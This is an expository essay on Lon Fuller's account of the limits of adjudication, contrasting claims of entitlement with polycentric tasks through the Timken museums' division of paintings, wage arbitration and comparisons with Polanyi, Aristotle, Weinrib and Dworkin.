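# What Adjudication Can Settle: Claims of Entitlement and the Allocation of Interacting Outcomes

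## What adjudication is and how the question about its limits arose

In adjudication, an impartial person hears proofs and arguments from those whom the decision will affect, and then rules. Courts, arbitrators and many administrative tribunals decide cases this way. Lon Fuller (1902–1978), a professor of jurisprudence at Harvard Law School, argued that some questions suit this procedure and others do not, however able the judge. His 1962 paper *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* gives an example of each. In the first, an employee claims a week's vacation under a labour contract, and the company answers that the contract gives him none. In the second, two museums inherit a collection of paintings "in equal shares", and the will does not say which museum gets which painting.

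The vacation claim suits a hearing. The answer is yes or no, the two sides want opposite answers, and the contract determines what each must prove. Whether a museum should get a given painting, however, depends on which others it gets, so neither museum can argue for one painting without assuming how all the rest will be divided. A judge could ask the parties to argue each possible division in turn, but the list is almost endless. Fuller claims that the difficulty lies in the task itself, and that a cleverer judge or a longer hearing would not remove it. Lawyers have disputed that claim ever since, and assessing it requires knowing what he meant by adjudication.

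### A definition that starts from the litigant

Fuller rejects defining a judge as someone who decides impartially and on good information, because people expect the same of supervisors, teachers and parents. Nor does he begin with the office of judge. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the long essay that contains his full argument, Fuller (1978) considers the objection that a judge is still a judge even if a litigant offers no argument, appeals only to emotion, or agrees to a throw of the dice. He replies that the judge at a livestock fair and the umpire at a baseball game must also be impartial, and the livestock judge might even be a government official, yet nobody has a right to present evidence and argue before them. The livestock judge may choose whether to listen to an exhibitor's case.

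Fuller defines adjudication from the perspective of the affected party, as a process of decision that guarantees that party the chance to take part by "presenting proofs and arguments for a decision in his favor". He does not call a process adjudication if the chance to be heard depends on the decision-maker's goodwill. A campaigner, for example, may address reasoned arguments to the electorate, and these may count for far more than his own vote, but no institution assures him that anyone will listen. A voter who falls asleep in front of the television breaks no guarantee of the kind a judge would break by sleeping through counsel's argument.

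The office of judge follows from the definition, because a right to present proofs and arguments presupposes someone who must consider them with an open mind. Fuller illustrates this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that the words "I accuse" presuppose an accuser, an accused, someone who hears the accusation, an act, and a principle that condemns the act.

The familiar restraints on judges follow too. A biased arbitrator undermines a party's participation because the proofs no longer bear on the result. Consulting one party privately also undermines participation, because the absent party cannot know what he has to answer. Fuller adds that consulting both parties separately does not solve the problem. Each then depends on the arbitrator's candour and intelligence to learn what the other has alleged, and neither can cross-examine.

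The same test counts against the popular picture of the judge as a silent umpire. If the parties don't know what troubles the arbitrator, they can't direct their arguments to it. Fuller therefore thinks a wise arbitrator should tell both sides, usually towards the end of the hearing, which arguments he finds hard to support or to answer. Doing so gives him a more active role and makes the hearing more useful to the parties.

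If adjudication is defined as whatever judges do, it has few limits. Judges in Fuller's day supervised insolvent businesses through receivers and drew up procedures for admission to the bar. Fuller knew this, and replied that such work is not adjudicative in the usual sense of the word. That part of the disagreement is verbal, but no definition can settle whether there are tasks for which a guaranteed chance to argue serves no purpose. If there are, a court that takes one on will either hear arguments as an empty formality or quietly do something other than adjudicate.

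### Voting, negotiation and managerial direction

Fuller compared adjudication with other ways of reaching a decision. Elections also guarantee the people affected a part in the decision by letting them vote, and contracts do so by letting them negotiate, in person or through representatives. Managerial direction, in which an authority pursues a common aim and may revise any part of the arrangement at any time, gives them no such guarantee. A good manager will ask them what they think, but the procedure does not require it.

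| Way of deciding | How those affected take part | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | They present proofs and arguments to an impartial decider | A decision that someone can defend on general grounds |
| Voting | They cast votes | The choice that has the broadest support |
| Negotiation | They offer, accept and refuse terms | Each party gives up what it values less for what it values more |
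| Managerial direction | They advise if the manager asks them | The common aim is achieved |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Fuller imagines a farmer with too many potatoes and only a handful of onions, who trades potatoes for onions. Asked to defend the contract, the farmer will say that it was good for him and good for the other man. Asked to defend it on general grounds, he will not understand the question. People do expect a judge to defend a decision on general grounds, but they do not expect this of a vote. Even if voters' preferences are emotional and inarticulate, one may accept the majority's choice because a society needs order, and order holds best with wide support. Fuller calls this an impoverished conception of democracy, though he thinks there is some truth in it. A judgment cannot be defended in this way. If the parties could take part only by giving reasons,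 and the decision does not even claim to rest on reasons, the hearing was a farce. Adjudication therefore bears what Fuller calls a "burden of rationality" that no other form of social ordering bears, and he considers this both its strength and its weakness.

Labour relations offer some evidence that people treat awards and agreements differently. An employer and a union may agree to change an arbitrator's award as freely as they may change their own contract. Fuller cites the arbitrator William Simkin, who remarked in 1959 that in practice they alter awards less readily. He also cites Jesse Freiden, who wrote in 1947 that a wage fixed by adjudication tends to spread to quite different situations, while one fixed by negotiation or a strike can stay local. Fuller's explanation is that people believe, or hope, that some ways of resolving a dispute are intrinsically right. These are practitioners'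 impressions (Simkin said he had no statistics), but they fit the contrast, since an award is meant to be correct and a correct answer is awkward to bargain away or to confine to one factory.

Each procedure also has questions it handles badly. Fuller uses the limits of elections to make the idea that adjudication has limits less strange. Voters can choose a president or approve a bond issue, but they cannot sensibly vote on how to deploy troops against an attack or on the cheapest way to build a bridge. A commander can deploy the troops because he is free to move one unit in response to moving another, and no unit has a right to its original position. Majority voting is also poor at rearranging relations within the group that votes. If fifty-one per cent slightly prefer one arrangement and forty-nine per cent strongly prefer another, the first wins, even though a deal might have left everyone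 better off.

### From planned economies to courtrooms

Fuller took his name for tasks like the museums' from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy and social theory. Polanyi wrote of "polycentric", or many-centred, tasks in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, trace the idea to his account of how science works, in which researchers choose their own problems and adjust their work to one another's results. A shared ideal, the truth, holds them together, but no authority can turn it into instructions because nobody yet knows what the truth is. Polanyi argued that if a single director controlled all the researchers, their joint effectiveness would fall to that of the director alone.

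Polanyi thought of the market in the same way, as a web of agents who constantly adjust to one another's decisions, and he used the comparison to argue against central economic planning. *Michael Polanyi's Critique of Economic Planning* (Bíró 2022) describes how his criticism shifted from the spirit and public emotion of planning's supporters to the administrative "unmanageability" and logical impossibility of planning itself. He made the later argument in a 1948 essay, which P2P Foundation's *Michael Polanyi on Self-Organization and Polycentricity* summarises. It depends on the span of control, meaning the number of subordinates whose work one superior can direct. In a hierarchy, adjustments between two subordinates have to pass through a superior, who can attend to only a few of them. Where people adjust to one another directly, all members of the system can adjust at the same time. Polanyi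 concluded that an economy of *n* productive units needs *n* times as many adjustments in a given time as a central authority could make. He argued from diagrams and imaginary economies, so the exact ratio depends on his assumptions about how much one office can handle. His more general conclusion, that central direction does worse as the system grows, is clearer than the ratio.

Polanyi wrote that even where exact calculation fails, one can approach a solution to a many-centred problem by "dealing with one centre at a time while supposing the others to be fixed", and then moving on to the next. He saw this as a model of coordination by independent mutual adjustment. *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), which quotes the passage, illustrates the idea with a weight hung from a framework, where each element adjusts to the stress without information about the whole load.

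Polanyi had asked whether one centre can do the work of many, and Fuller took over the concept to ask whether a hearing can. He imagined a socialist regime whose courts set every wage and price. Fuller names two suitable methods for such tasks, contract and managerial direction. Polanyi held that the second was impossible for a whole economy. The two positions are compatible, since a manager who can run a factory may still be unable to run a nation's industry, but the difference between them is easy to miss. Aligica and Tarko report Fuller as holding, as a rule of thumb, that the risk of judicial error grows with the number of parties affected. Fuller did think the number significant, but he wrote that the fundamental point was that each possible award would have its own repercussions and might affect a different set of people.

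Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, whose work Aligica and Tarko go on to describe, later applied the word "polycentric" to American metropolitan areas with many overlapping governments and police departments. They used "polycentric governance" to mean rule by many centres of decision, whereas Fuller called a task polycentric if its outcomes interact, whoever decides it.

Fuller worked on the argument for years but never published all of it. According to the editor's note to his essay, he circulated a first version to a legal philosophy discussion group at Harvard Law School in 1957. He expanded it in 1959 for his jurisprudence course and a round table of the Association of American Law Schools, and refined it again for the classroom in 1961. Fuller published parts of it in a 1960 article for international lawyers, "Adjudication and the Rule of Law", and in the labour arbitration paper, which appeared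 in the *Wisconsin Law Review* in 1963. The editor believes that he held back the rest because he meant to expand it into a book, which by 1960 had the title *The Principles of Social Order*. He died in April 1978 without completing the book, and the *Harvard Law Review* printed the 1961 version that December. Abram Chayes had already taken up the idea in 1976, and Donald Horowitz in 1977.

According to Warner's 1986 dissertation, *Law and Social Order in Lon L. Fuller and F. A. Hayek*, the planned book was meant to challenge what Fuller called the doctrine of "the infinite pliability of social arrangements". On this view, a society first settles its ends and then shapes its institutions to serve them, and within the limits of its resources it can find a suitable institution for any end. Fuller thought that procedures have a character of their own and that choosing one rules out some of the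 ends it might have been used to serve. Showing that courts cannot do certain work well, even when everyone wants them to, would be direct evidence against the doctrine.

Fuller had a more immediate target in labour arbitration. In 1960 Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Supreme Court that the parties expect an arbitrator to consider productivity, shop morale and whether tensions will rise or fall, so far as their agreement permits. Fuller thought this gave arbitrators licence to drop the restraints of judicial office, and most of his advice to them was to keep those restraints.

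American lawyers of the time had both academic and practical reasons to care about the limits of adjudication. Two of Fuller's Harvard colleagues, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, were revising teaching materials called *The Legal Process*, which led a generation of law teachers to ask which questions should be decided by courts, legislatures, agencies or private agreement. Federal agencies were allotting air routes and television channels after formal hearings, and Fuller thought the agencies most likely to fall short of judicial standards were almost always those with something to apportion. This was his judgment as a lawyer, and he gave no count to support it. Litigants were also asking courts to redraw election districts to match the population, a demand that reached the Supreme Court in *Baker v. Carr*, decided in 1962. Fuller held that his argument bore on whether courts should take up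 that task but did not decide the matter in advance.

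## Claims of entitlement

Someone who says "Give me that!" may be begging or threatening to take by force something he admits is not his. Fuller argues that if he instead says "Give that to me, I have a right to it", he necessarily asserts that there is some principle or standard by which others can test his right. This assertion turns a demand into a claim of entitlement. The other side can now answer that no such standard exists, that it does not cover the case, or that the facts are different. Nobody can answer a beggar this way, because he has not asserted anything that could be false.

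A claim of entitlement can be mistaken. An employee who misreads his contract and demands a week's vacation has still made one, since his claim can be checked against the contract. The standard can also come from outside the document the parties signed. Fuller describes employers who promised a bonus to workers who stayed for a set time, under contracts stating that the bonus was a gratuity and created no legal liability. When the employers refused to pay workers who had stayed, the courts ruled for the workers. The contract's wording was against them, but they could appeal to a broader principle that an employer may not win a worker's loyalty with a promise and then use such a clause to avoid keeping it.

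A party can also present a wish as a right. Fuller observed that whatever people submit to a court tends to become a claim of right or an accusation of fault. A museum that wants a particular Renoir can say it has a right to the painting, in the same words the employee uses about his vacation. But a will that leaves the museum an equal share of a collection gives it a right to a share without connecting that share to the Renoir. The wording of a demand therefore cannot show whether it is a claim of entitlement. One has to find the standard and see whether it bears on the thing demanded.

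### Yes or no, more or less

The vacation claim is a yes-or-no question, one of two kinds of question that Fuller says normally fit a hearing, and he adds the condition that the outcome directly affects no one else. The example meets this condition only roughly. Fuller imagines a company representative who fears that a ruling for the employee will carry over to similar cases and prove expensive. The representative would like to tell the arbitrator this in private, because the union might later treat the remark as an admission that the carry-over is justified. Fuller replies that the representative cannot have it both ways, and that every formal procedure has its inconveniences and drawbacks. The ruling may well matter to other employees, but the arbitrator can decide this claim without first settling theirs.

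A more-or-less question has a range of answers. If a plaintiff asks for $10,000 in damages and the defendant says he owes nothing, the court may award any sum in between. Fuller considers it important that all the possible awards are points along a straight line. He does not explain why, but we can infer that it matters because each party knows in which direction to argue. The plaintiff prefers every higher award to every lower one, and the defendant prefers the reverse. Each piece of evidence, such as a medical bill or a sign that the injury was slight, supports a higher or lower award.

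The number of possible answers has little effect on how hard a question is to argue. The court can choose from 10,001 awards in whole dollars. Thirteen paintings can go to two museums in only 2¹³, or 8,192, ways, yet the museums would find their question much harder to argue. Neither museum has a single direction in which to argue, because some divisions suit both museums better than others do, and moving one or two pictures can turn a good division into a poor one.

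Many cases combine the two kinds of question. If a company has dismissed an employee, the arbitrator may have to decide whether to reinstate him and then how much back pay he should get. Fuller does not think this combination makes a case unsuitable for adjudication, and the arbitrator can decide the questions in order.

*Juridical Bivalence and The Rule of Law* (Paes, 2026) disputes the assumption that legal questions take a yes-or-no form, in which a standard either applies or does not and a court must always find a party liable or not liable. If Paes is right, the yes-or-no form comes partly from how courts announce their decisions. This would do little harm to Fuller's account, because he already accepts questions of degree. A standard that applied to some extent could still give an answer on a single scale, with one party arguing for more and the other for less.

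### Fuller's argument in steps

Fuller does not set out his argument as a list of premises, but it has roughly this structure:

1. Adjudication guarantees the affected parties a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments.
2. That chance has meaning only if the parties can direct their proofs and arguments to a definite issue, under a standard that shows which proofs are relevant and how strong the arguments are.
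3. Some tasks offer no such issue.
4. Those tasks therefore lie outside adjudication.

The first premise comes from Fuller's definition, and its plausibility depends largely on what "affected" means. Under a system of precedent, a ruling binds later litigants who had no chance to argue. Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity – A Fatal Objection to the Adjudication of Environmental Rights?*, points out that hardly any common-law decision is confined to the parties before the court, and that countless people live under rulings they could not have influenced. If courts had to hear everyone affected by a decision, they would almost never adjudicate. The premise is defensible only if it is limited to people whom the decision affects directly. Fuller does write "directly" when he describes the vacation claim, but he gives no rule for telling direct effects from indirect ones. Owen Fiss's rival account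 starts from the public values that judges are there to uphold rather than from the parties.

The second premise requires a standard as well as an issue. Fuller asks only that both parties know where to look for the standard, so that they can judge what to prove and what to argue. He concedes that every system of rules yields occasional cases that could go either way with equal persuasiveness. *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design* (Dorf 2003) starts from the fact that legal and constitutional rules often fail to give determinate answers to concrete controversies. If Fuller required the standard to dictate the result, his argument would therefore exclude a large part of what courts do, including much of constitutional law.

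A loose standard may even work better than a tight one. Fuller thinks most arbitrators would rather decide dismissals under a clause requiring "just cause" than under a detailed table of offences. A seemingly simple rule against keeping liquor in a locker becomes hard to apply if the employee testifies that he bought the bottle at lunchtime, on a doctor's orders, for his ailing grandmother. A "just cause" clause lets both sides argue about whether this excuses him, while a table of offences forces the arbitrator to ignore it or find some way around the wording.

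It is less clear who decides whether a standard exists. In 1957 a federal appeals court heard a union's request for an order to arbitrate its claim that General Electric had put four men in too low a job classification. The contract listed the labour grades by number, with a rate of pay for each, but did not describe the duties. The court refused the order because it found nothing for an arbitrator to interpret or apply. Fuller answers that a number can acquire a meaning from the practice of a plant, just as a job title can, and that an arbitrator with very wide experience of classifying draftsmen might have decided the case with some assurance. The judges may therefore have missed a standard that such an arbitrator could have used, so whether a usable standard exists can depend partly on what the decider knows.

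The second premise, that a hearing without a standard has no meaning, seems right in Fuller's narrow sense of "meaning". He wants participation through which reasons can control the result, and he writes that without a rational standard the litigant's part becomes "an empty form". If a roll of the dice would be as rational as any ruling, a better argument cannot make one ruling more justified than another. The premise is false if "meaning" also covers other benefits of a hearing. Residents who speak at a public meeting about a new road may give the planners new information, and may value the chance to speak, even if nobody has fixed a test for choosing the route.

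The third premise is weaker than it looks, because whether a dispute offers an issue to argue about can depend on how the dispute is described. The museums have nothing definite to argue about if the question is "Who should get which paintings?", but "Is this proposed division equal?" is a yes-or-no question, though they may still disagree about what "equal" means. Fuller's argument applies only to the first question. To show that an entire dispute is unfit for a court, one would have to show that no useful redescription is available, and Fuller's examples don't show this.

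Fuller also stops short of a ban, accepting that a court facing a dire emergency or a clear constitutional direction may feel compelled to do the best it can with such a task. He denies only that it can do so within the restraints that normally surround judicial office.

### The duty to answer the arguments

Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor at Berkeley, took up the second premise in *Participation, Responsiveness, and the Consultative Process*, an essay that the *Harvard Law Review* printed in 1978 alongside Fuller's. Fuller had defined adjudication by what the parties may do, and Eisenberg asked what the judge owes them in return. He answered that the judge must attend to what the parties say, explain his decision in a way that responds to the substance of what they said, and base the decision on their proofs and arguments.

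The third duty is the hardest to meet. Suppose a judge hears the two museums argue about three possible divisions of the paintings and then adopts a fourth, which he worked out alone. He may have listened carefully and may explain in his opinion why he rejected all three. But neither museum had a chance to argue against the fourth, and the reasons for it need not come from anything either museum argued. He could hold another hearing on the fourth, but the objections might lead him to a fifth.

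Eisenberg also described a "consultative process", in which an official must hear from the people concerned but need not base the decision only on what they say. The planners at the public meeting work this way. The category is useful because it explains the value of hearings that have no governing standard without calling them adjudication.

Eisenberg's account works best alongside Fuller's, not as a replacement for it. One reason to think it replaces Fuller's is that a judge can fail to respond even in the simplest cases, for example by rejecting the vacation claim on a reading of the contract that neither side proposed. Nothing is wrong with the task there, and the judge can cure the failure by airing his doubts before he rules, as Fuller advises. Fuller adds that an arbitrator can summarise each side's arguments and ask the parties to correct the summary. So a failure to respond does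 not prove that the question was unfit for a hearing. Eisenberg's duties help one recognise the failure, but one still needs Fuller's analysis of the task to explain why a further hearing cures it in the vacation case and may not in the museums' case. Eisenberg's account strengthens the second premise by making clear what a meaningless hearing lacks.

### No standard, or no separate issue

A question can be unfit for a hearing because nobody has a standard for answering it, or because the right answer depends on the answers to many other questions. Either defect can occur without the other, but people often confuse them. The museums' case makes this easy, since "in equal shares" is vague and which museum should get one painting also depends on which gets the others.

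Suppose a will leaves one painting "to one of the two museums", with no indication of how to choose. Only the painting is at stake, and no other award depends on who gets it. The museums want opposite answers, and the question is as simple in form as the vacation claim. But neither museum can give a reason why it, rather than the other, should get the painting, so a court would probably hold that the gift fails for uncertainty.

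Engineers have good standards for designing a bridge, such as strength and cost, and can defend a finished design on rational grounds. But Fuller points out that there is no rational ground for saying that Girder A should meet Girder B at an angle of eighteen degrees without considering the structure of the whole bridge. Although the standards are sound, the angle is not a separate issue, because an advocate for eighteen degrees would have to assume where all the other girders go.

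Fuller reports that international lawyers have mostly called a dispute "non-justiciable", meaning unfit for a court to decide, when there was no standard for deciding it. He accepts their reasoning, since a judge is someone who applies a principle, and nobody can act as a judge without one. He then leaves the availability of standards aside and turns to what he calls the more basic question of which kinds of problem adjudication can solve.

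American courts have also tended to ask whether they have a standard to apply. In *Baker v. Carr* the Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge election districts with very unequal populations. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) it refused to let federal courts hear claims that a party had drawn districts to its own advantage. Judges could measure whether populations were equal, but the Court found no manageable standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much. Interaction cannot explain the difference, because moving one boundary changes the neighbouring district in both kinds of case.

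The two defects also call for different remedies. If a standard is missing, someone can supply it. Arbitrators who set wages for a new labour contract have no existing agreement to apply, and Fuller thinks their difficulty is having too many standards, all of them conservative because they aim to restore some balance that events have disturbed. He quotes the economist Barbara Wootton, who argued in 1945 that where there are no rules, impartiality can only mean restoring the status quo. George W. Taylor, whom Fuller also cites, proposed that the parties state the criteria for the arbitrator's decision in the agreement that submits the dispute to arbitration. This could work well for a single wage rate, but it would help much less if the arbitrator had to set the rates for every job in a plant, because the right rate for one job would depend on the rates for the others, whatever criteria the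 parties had chosen.

### Aristotle, Weinrib and Dworkin

The oldest rival to Fuller's way of dividing the questions comes from Aristotle. Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes distributive justice, which governs the sharing of honours, money and other common goods, from corrective justice, which puts right a wrong or loss between two people. In a just distribution, shares are proportional to merit, so if two people's merits are *A* and *B*, their shares *c* and *d* should satisfy *A*/*B* = *c*/*d*. Aristotle notes that people accept this principle but disagree about what counts as merit. Democrats count free birth, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence.

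In corrective justice, as Aristotle describes it, the judge ignores merit, looks only at the harm, and treats the parties as equals. It makes no difference whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse. Aristotle compares the judge to someone who finds a line cut into unequal parts, takes from the longer part whatever exceeds half, and adds it to the shorter. This is close to Fuller's picture of damages, in which there are two parties and one quantity, and what one gains the other loses.

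Ernest Weinrib, a legal theorist at the University of Toronto, built a modern account of private law on this contrast. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), he argues that a lawsuit joins two people as the doer and the sufferer of the same wrong, so the reason the plaintiff should receive damages must also be the reason this defendant should pay them. On this view, the defendant's insurance is a bad reason because it bears on who could best absorb the loss, and many people who did no wrong could absorb it too. A distribution can include any number of people, and Weinrib considers the choice of its purpose a political matter.

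Aristotle and Fuller often draw the line in the same place, but they would differ over a sickness benefit. Suppose a statute promises a fixed weekly payment to every resident who meets certain medical conditions, and the state will pay however many people qualify. Aristotle would class the payments as a distribution, because the community is sharing out a common fund by a criterion. Under Fuller's test, a claim to the benefit is suitable for a hearing, because the claimant either meets the conditions or does not, and the ruling leaves everyone else's payment unchanged. Weinrib could reply that the legislature made the distribution and the tribunal only applies it. That is fair, but it means that a tribunal can hear claims arising from a distribution, provided that someone else has chosen the criterion and the awards do not interact. If the fund were capped, Fuller's answer might change because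 the awards could then interact, but Aristotle would still class the payments as a distribution.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished arguments of policy from arguments of principle. In *Hard Cases* (1975), he says that an argument of policy defends a decision because it advances some goal of the whole community, while an argument of principle defends it because it respects someone's right. He thought that judges should decide civil cases on arguments of principle, even when no rule settles the case. A legislature that subsidises an aircraft maker to strengthen national defence acts on policy. But once the statute has promised the subsidy, a maker who sues for it can argue from principle, because he claims only what the statute gives him. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, quotes a later formulation in which Dworkin describes legal rights as those "properly enforceable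 on demand through adjudicative and coercive institutions".

This comes close to Fuller's claim of entitlement, and both men would send the vacation dispute to a judge. They differ over the paintings. Each museum has a legal right under the will, and neither has to appeal to the welfare of the community, so Dworkin's distinction does not disqualify a judge from dividing the collection. Dworkin also held that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which the judge has a duty to seek. Fuller can grant much of this, and says himself that one can imagine a best division, the one most useful to both museums. But he objects that the museums could not reach it by arguing in open court.

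## Outcomes that interact

The museums in Fuller's example were the Metropolitan Museum in New York and the National Gallery of Art in Washington. In 1959 Mrs Timken, a wealthy New Yorker, died and left them a collection worth millions of dollars, with pictures from different periods, countries and schools. According to Fuller, the probate judge remarked that the parties seemed to have a real problem, and a lawyer for one of the museums replied, "We are good friends. We will work it out somehow or other." By the following May the museums had agreed on a division.

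How much each museum wanted a painting depended on which others it would get and on the gaps in the large collection it already owned. If the Gallery got the Renoir, it might care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, an American picture. Fuller calls a task with this kind of interaction polycentric. In his labour paper he writes that the possible divisions are scattered over a "checkerboard", where the best may be only a few moves from the worst, whereas possible awards of damages lie along a line.

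### Separable and interacting outcomes

Fuller gives no formula, but the idea can be stated exactly. Let v(S) be what a set of paintings S is worth to a museum. Outcomes are separable if every set is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone:

v(S) = the sum of v({i}) over every painting i in S

Two outcomes interact if the value of having both differs from the sum of their separate values. Two similar landscapes may be worth less than that sum because they fill the same gap in a collection, while two portraits painted as a pair may be worth far more together than apart.

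Suppose the court aims to maximize the paintings' total value to the two museums. If outcomes are separable, it can ask which museum values each painting more. Twenty paintings then need twenty hearings, which can be held in any order because no ruling affects another. If outcomes interact, the court has to ask how much painting *i* adds to the set *S* of other paintings the museum is getting, which is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount depends on *S*, so the court must compare whole divisions. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide *n* paintings between two museums, which is 8 for three paintings and 1,048,576 for twenty. A court that sat 2,000 hours a year and spent an hour on each division would need more than five centuries to hear them all.

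Suppose the Metropolitan values a Renoir at 6, a Cézanne at 6 and a Bellows at 2, while the National Gallery values them at 5, 5 and 3. Once either museum has the Renoir or the Cézanne, the other of those two adds only 1. The Bellows adds its full value whatever else the museum has.

| Metropolitan gets | National Gallery gets | Value to Metropolitan | Value to Gallery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
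| Renoir, Cézanne, Bellows | nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Renoir, Cézanne | Bellows | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Renoir, Bellows | Cézanne | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Cézanne, Bellows | Renoir | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Renoir | Cézanne, Bellows | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Cézanne | Renoir, Bellows | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Bellows | Renoir, Cézanne | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| nothing | Renoir, Cézanne, Bellows | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A court that considers the pictures one at a time will give the Renoir to the Metropolitan, which values it at 6, rather than to the Gallery, which values it at 5. It will also give the Cézanne to the Metropolitan and the Bellows to the Gallery. Each ruling looks correct on the evidence about that picture, but the total value is 10, while the best division yields 14.

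The mistake comes from deciding who should have the Renoir separately from who should have the Cézanne. If the Gallery has the Cézanne, the Renoir adds 6 at the Metropolitan and 1 at the Gallery. If the Metropolitan has the Cézanne, the Renoir adds 1 there and 5 at the Gallery. So the Metropolitan's lawyer should win the Renoir only if the Gallery has the Cézanne.

A small change can also greatly reduce the total. Giving the Renoir and the Bellows to the Metropolitan yields 13, one less than the best division. If the judge then moves only the Renoir, the total drops to 8, the lowest of any of the eight divisions. The best division is just two moves from the worst, as Fuller said it might be.

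The Bellows is easier to allocate. It adds 2 to the total at the Metropolitan and 3 at the Gallery, wherever the French pictures go, so a judge who wanted only the greatest total could decide its placement in a separate hearing. One part of an allocation can therefore be separable even if the rest is not.

Eight divisions are also few enough for a judge to show the museums the whole table and hear them on every row. Interaction alone therefore doesn't make a hearing impracticable. But when outcomes interact, the judge can't break the list of divisions into separate questions, so a hearing becomes impracticable if the list is long. Length alone isn't an obstacle either, since judges can hear claims for damages even though thousands of awards are possible. The museums' real case was hard because the list was long and could not be broken up.

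Polanyi thought people could approach a solution to a many-centred problem step by step, which here means improving a division one picture at a time. This works for the pictures in the table, where moving a single picture whenever the move raises the total eventually leads to 14 from any starting point. It can fail if things are worth more together. Suppose each museum values either of two portraits alone at 2, while the pair is worth 9 to the Gallery and 10 to the Metropolitan. If the Gallery has both, moving one cuts the total from 9 to 4. A court that considered one portrait at a time would therefore leave both at the Gallery, although giving both to the Metropolitan would raise the total to 10. Even where the method works, each step gives the museums a new proposal to argue about.

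### Total value and equal shares

Mrs Timken left the paintings "in equal shares" and did not ask for the greatest total value, so anyone who ranks the possible divisions by total value is making some choices on her behalf.

Adding the museums' values together makes sense only if a unit of value to one equals a unit of value to the other. In the example each museum values the whole collection at 9, which puts them on a common scale, but this is a convention. Suppose the Gallery multiplied all its figures by ten. It would then value the pictures at 50, 50 and 30, with the second French picture adding only 10 once it had the first. Giving the Gallery everything would now yield 90, while the division that was best before would yield 86. The Gallery's wishes would be the same, so a judge would need a reason to prefer one scale to the other. He would also have to trust the figures, and each museum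 would have a motive to exaggerate.

The total also doesn't show who gets the value. A division worth 14 to one museum and nothing to the other would have the same total as one worth 7 to each, even though the first is clearly unequal.

"Equal" could mean that the two piles would sell for the same price, but Fuller calls that a conjectural standard and thinks it misses much of what the museums need. It could also mean that each museum gets at least 4.5, half of what the whole collection is worth to it. Four of the eight divisions meet that standard, two with a total value of 13 and two with a total of 14. All four put the French pictures in different museums, so the Renoir may go to the Metropolitan only if the Cézanne goes to the Gallery. Fuller's point about interaction therefore holds even when total value is not the measure.

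### Awards that share a limit

Outcomes that draw on the same limited stock can interact even when their values simply add up. Fuller gives an example from labour relations, which he thought was that field's nearest counterpart to the Timken will. A company and a union agree that some jobs in a plant pay too little compared with others. They set aside a sum equal to a general raise of five cents an hour, to fund unequal raises that will rebalance the wage scale. If they cannot agree on these raises, an arbitrator decides.

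In a plant with 100 workers, the fund comes to $5 an hour. If the arbitrator gives ten welders 20 cents each, that uses $2 and leaves an average of just over 3 cents each for the other ninety workers. Even if the welders have excellent evidence about their own work, the arbitrator cannot determine whether they should have the 20 cents without also considering the crane drivers and everybody else.

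Fuller thinks it very unlikely that the parties will agree on most jobs and leave only a few for the arbitrator. Every job competes with every other, so a tentative agreement on one lapses if the parties fail to settle the whole scale, and the arbitrator usually has to start from scratch.

A football team has a different kind of limit, because each position takes one player. Eleven players can fill eleven positions in 11 × 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 39,916,800 ways. If a player's worth in a position did not depend on where his teammates played, the coach could record each player's worth in each position in a table of 121 figures, and mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best line-up from such a table without trying them all. But Fuller supposes that moving a player has "carryover effects" on the rest, and that these differ depending on whether Jones plays quarterback or left end.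 For example, a quarterback who throws long passes is worth more with a fast receiver. The 121 figures are then not enough, and Jones cannot show that he ought to be quarterback by proving only how well he throws.

### Who is affected by the award

Fuller's largest example is a socialist regime whose courts set all wages and prices. He accepts the obvious objection that courts are too slow, but thinks another is more fundamental. He supposes that a rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for thirty kinds of steel, twenty kinds of plastics and an endless range of woods and other metals. The prices of those materials should then change, which has further effects elsewhere.

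Fuller argues that a price rise of three cents a pound, or four, or five, would each have different repercussions and might call for a new definition of the "parties affected". Setting a price is therefore not just a question of more or less, even though a price is a single number that sellers want higher and buyers want lower, much as a plaintiff and a defendant argue over damages.

Suppose the makers of window frames would go on buying aluminium after a three-cent rise in its price but switch to wood after a four-cent rise. The sawmills have a large stake in whether the court chooses three cents or four, and none in whether it chooses one or two. The court is supposed to hear the sawmills before it decides, but it cannot know whether to hear them without some idea of its award. Even if it summoned everyone whom any possible price might affect, the sawmill owners would have to guess what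 it would do about steel, plastics and wages, which it is also setting, and the makers of steel and plastics would have to guess what it would do about wood.

A question can be unfit for a hearing even when its possible answers fall along a single scale. Damages suit a court because the possible awards fall along such a scale and because the same two parties ordinarily bear the effects, whatever the amount.

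The number of people affected matters less than whether their outcomes interact. The outcomes in the Timken case interacted even though it had only two parties, while the uncapped sickness benefit could have a million claimants whose cases a tribunal hears one by one. More parties usually means more ways for awards to interfere with each other, but if the awards don't interfere, more parties only means more hearings.

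He compares the situation to a spider's web. A pull on one strand spreads tension through the web in a complicated pattern, and a pull from a different angle produces a different pattern. The 1978 essay adds that doubling the pull will probably not simply double each tension, especially if a weak strand snaps. A court therefore can't assume that a four-cent rise would affect the timber trade four times as much as a one-cent rise, and good evidence about a small change may be a poor guide to a large one.

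### Difficult cases that are not polycentric

Fuller thought judges struggle with technical subjects, but this is separate from his point about interacting outcomes. In March 1960 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the American federal courts, approved a handbook for long trials containing an analysis of the trouble judges have with patent and antitrust cases. Fuller believed that every item in this analysis applied equally to complicated labour cases.

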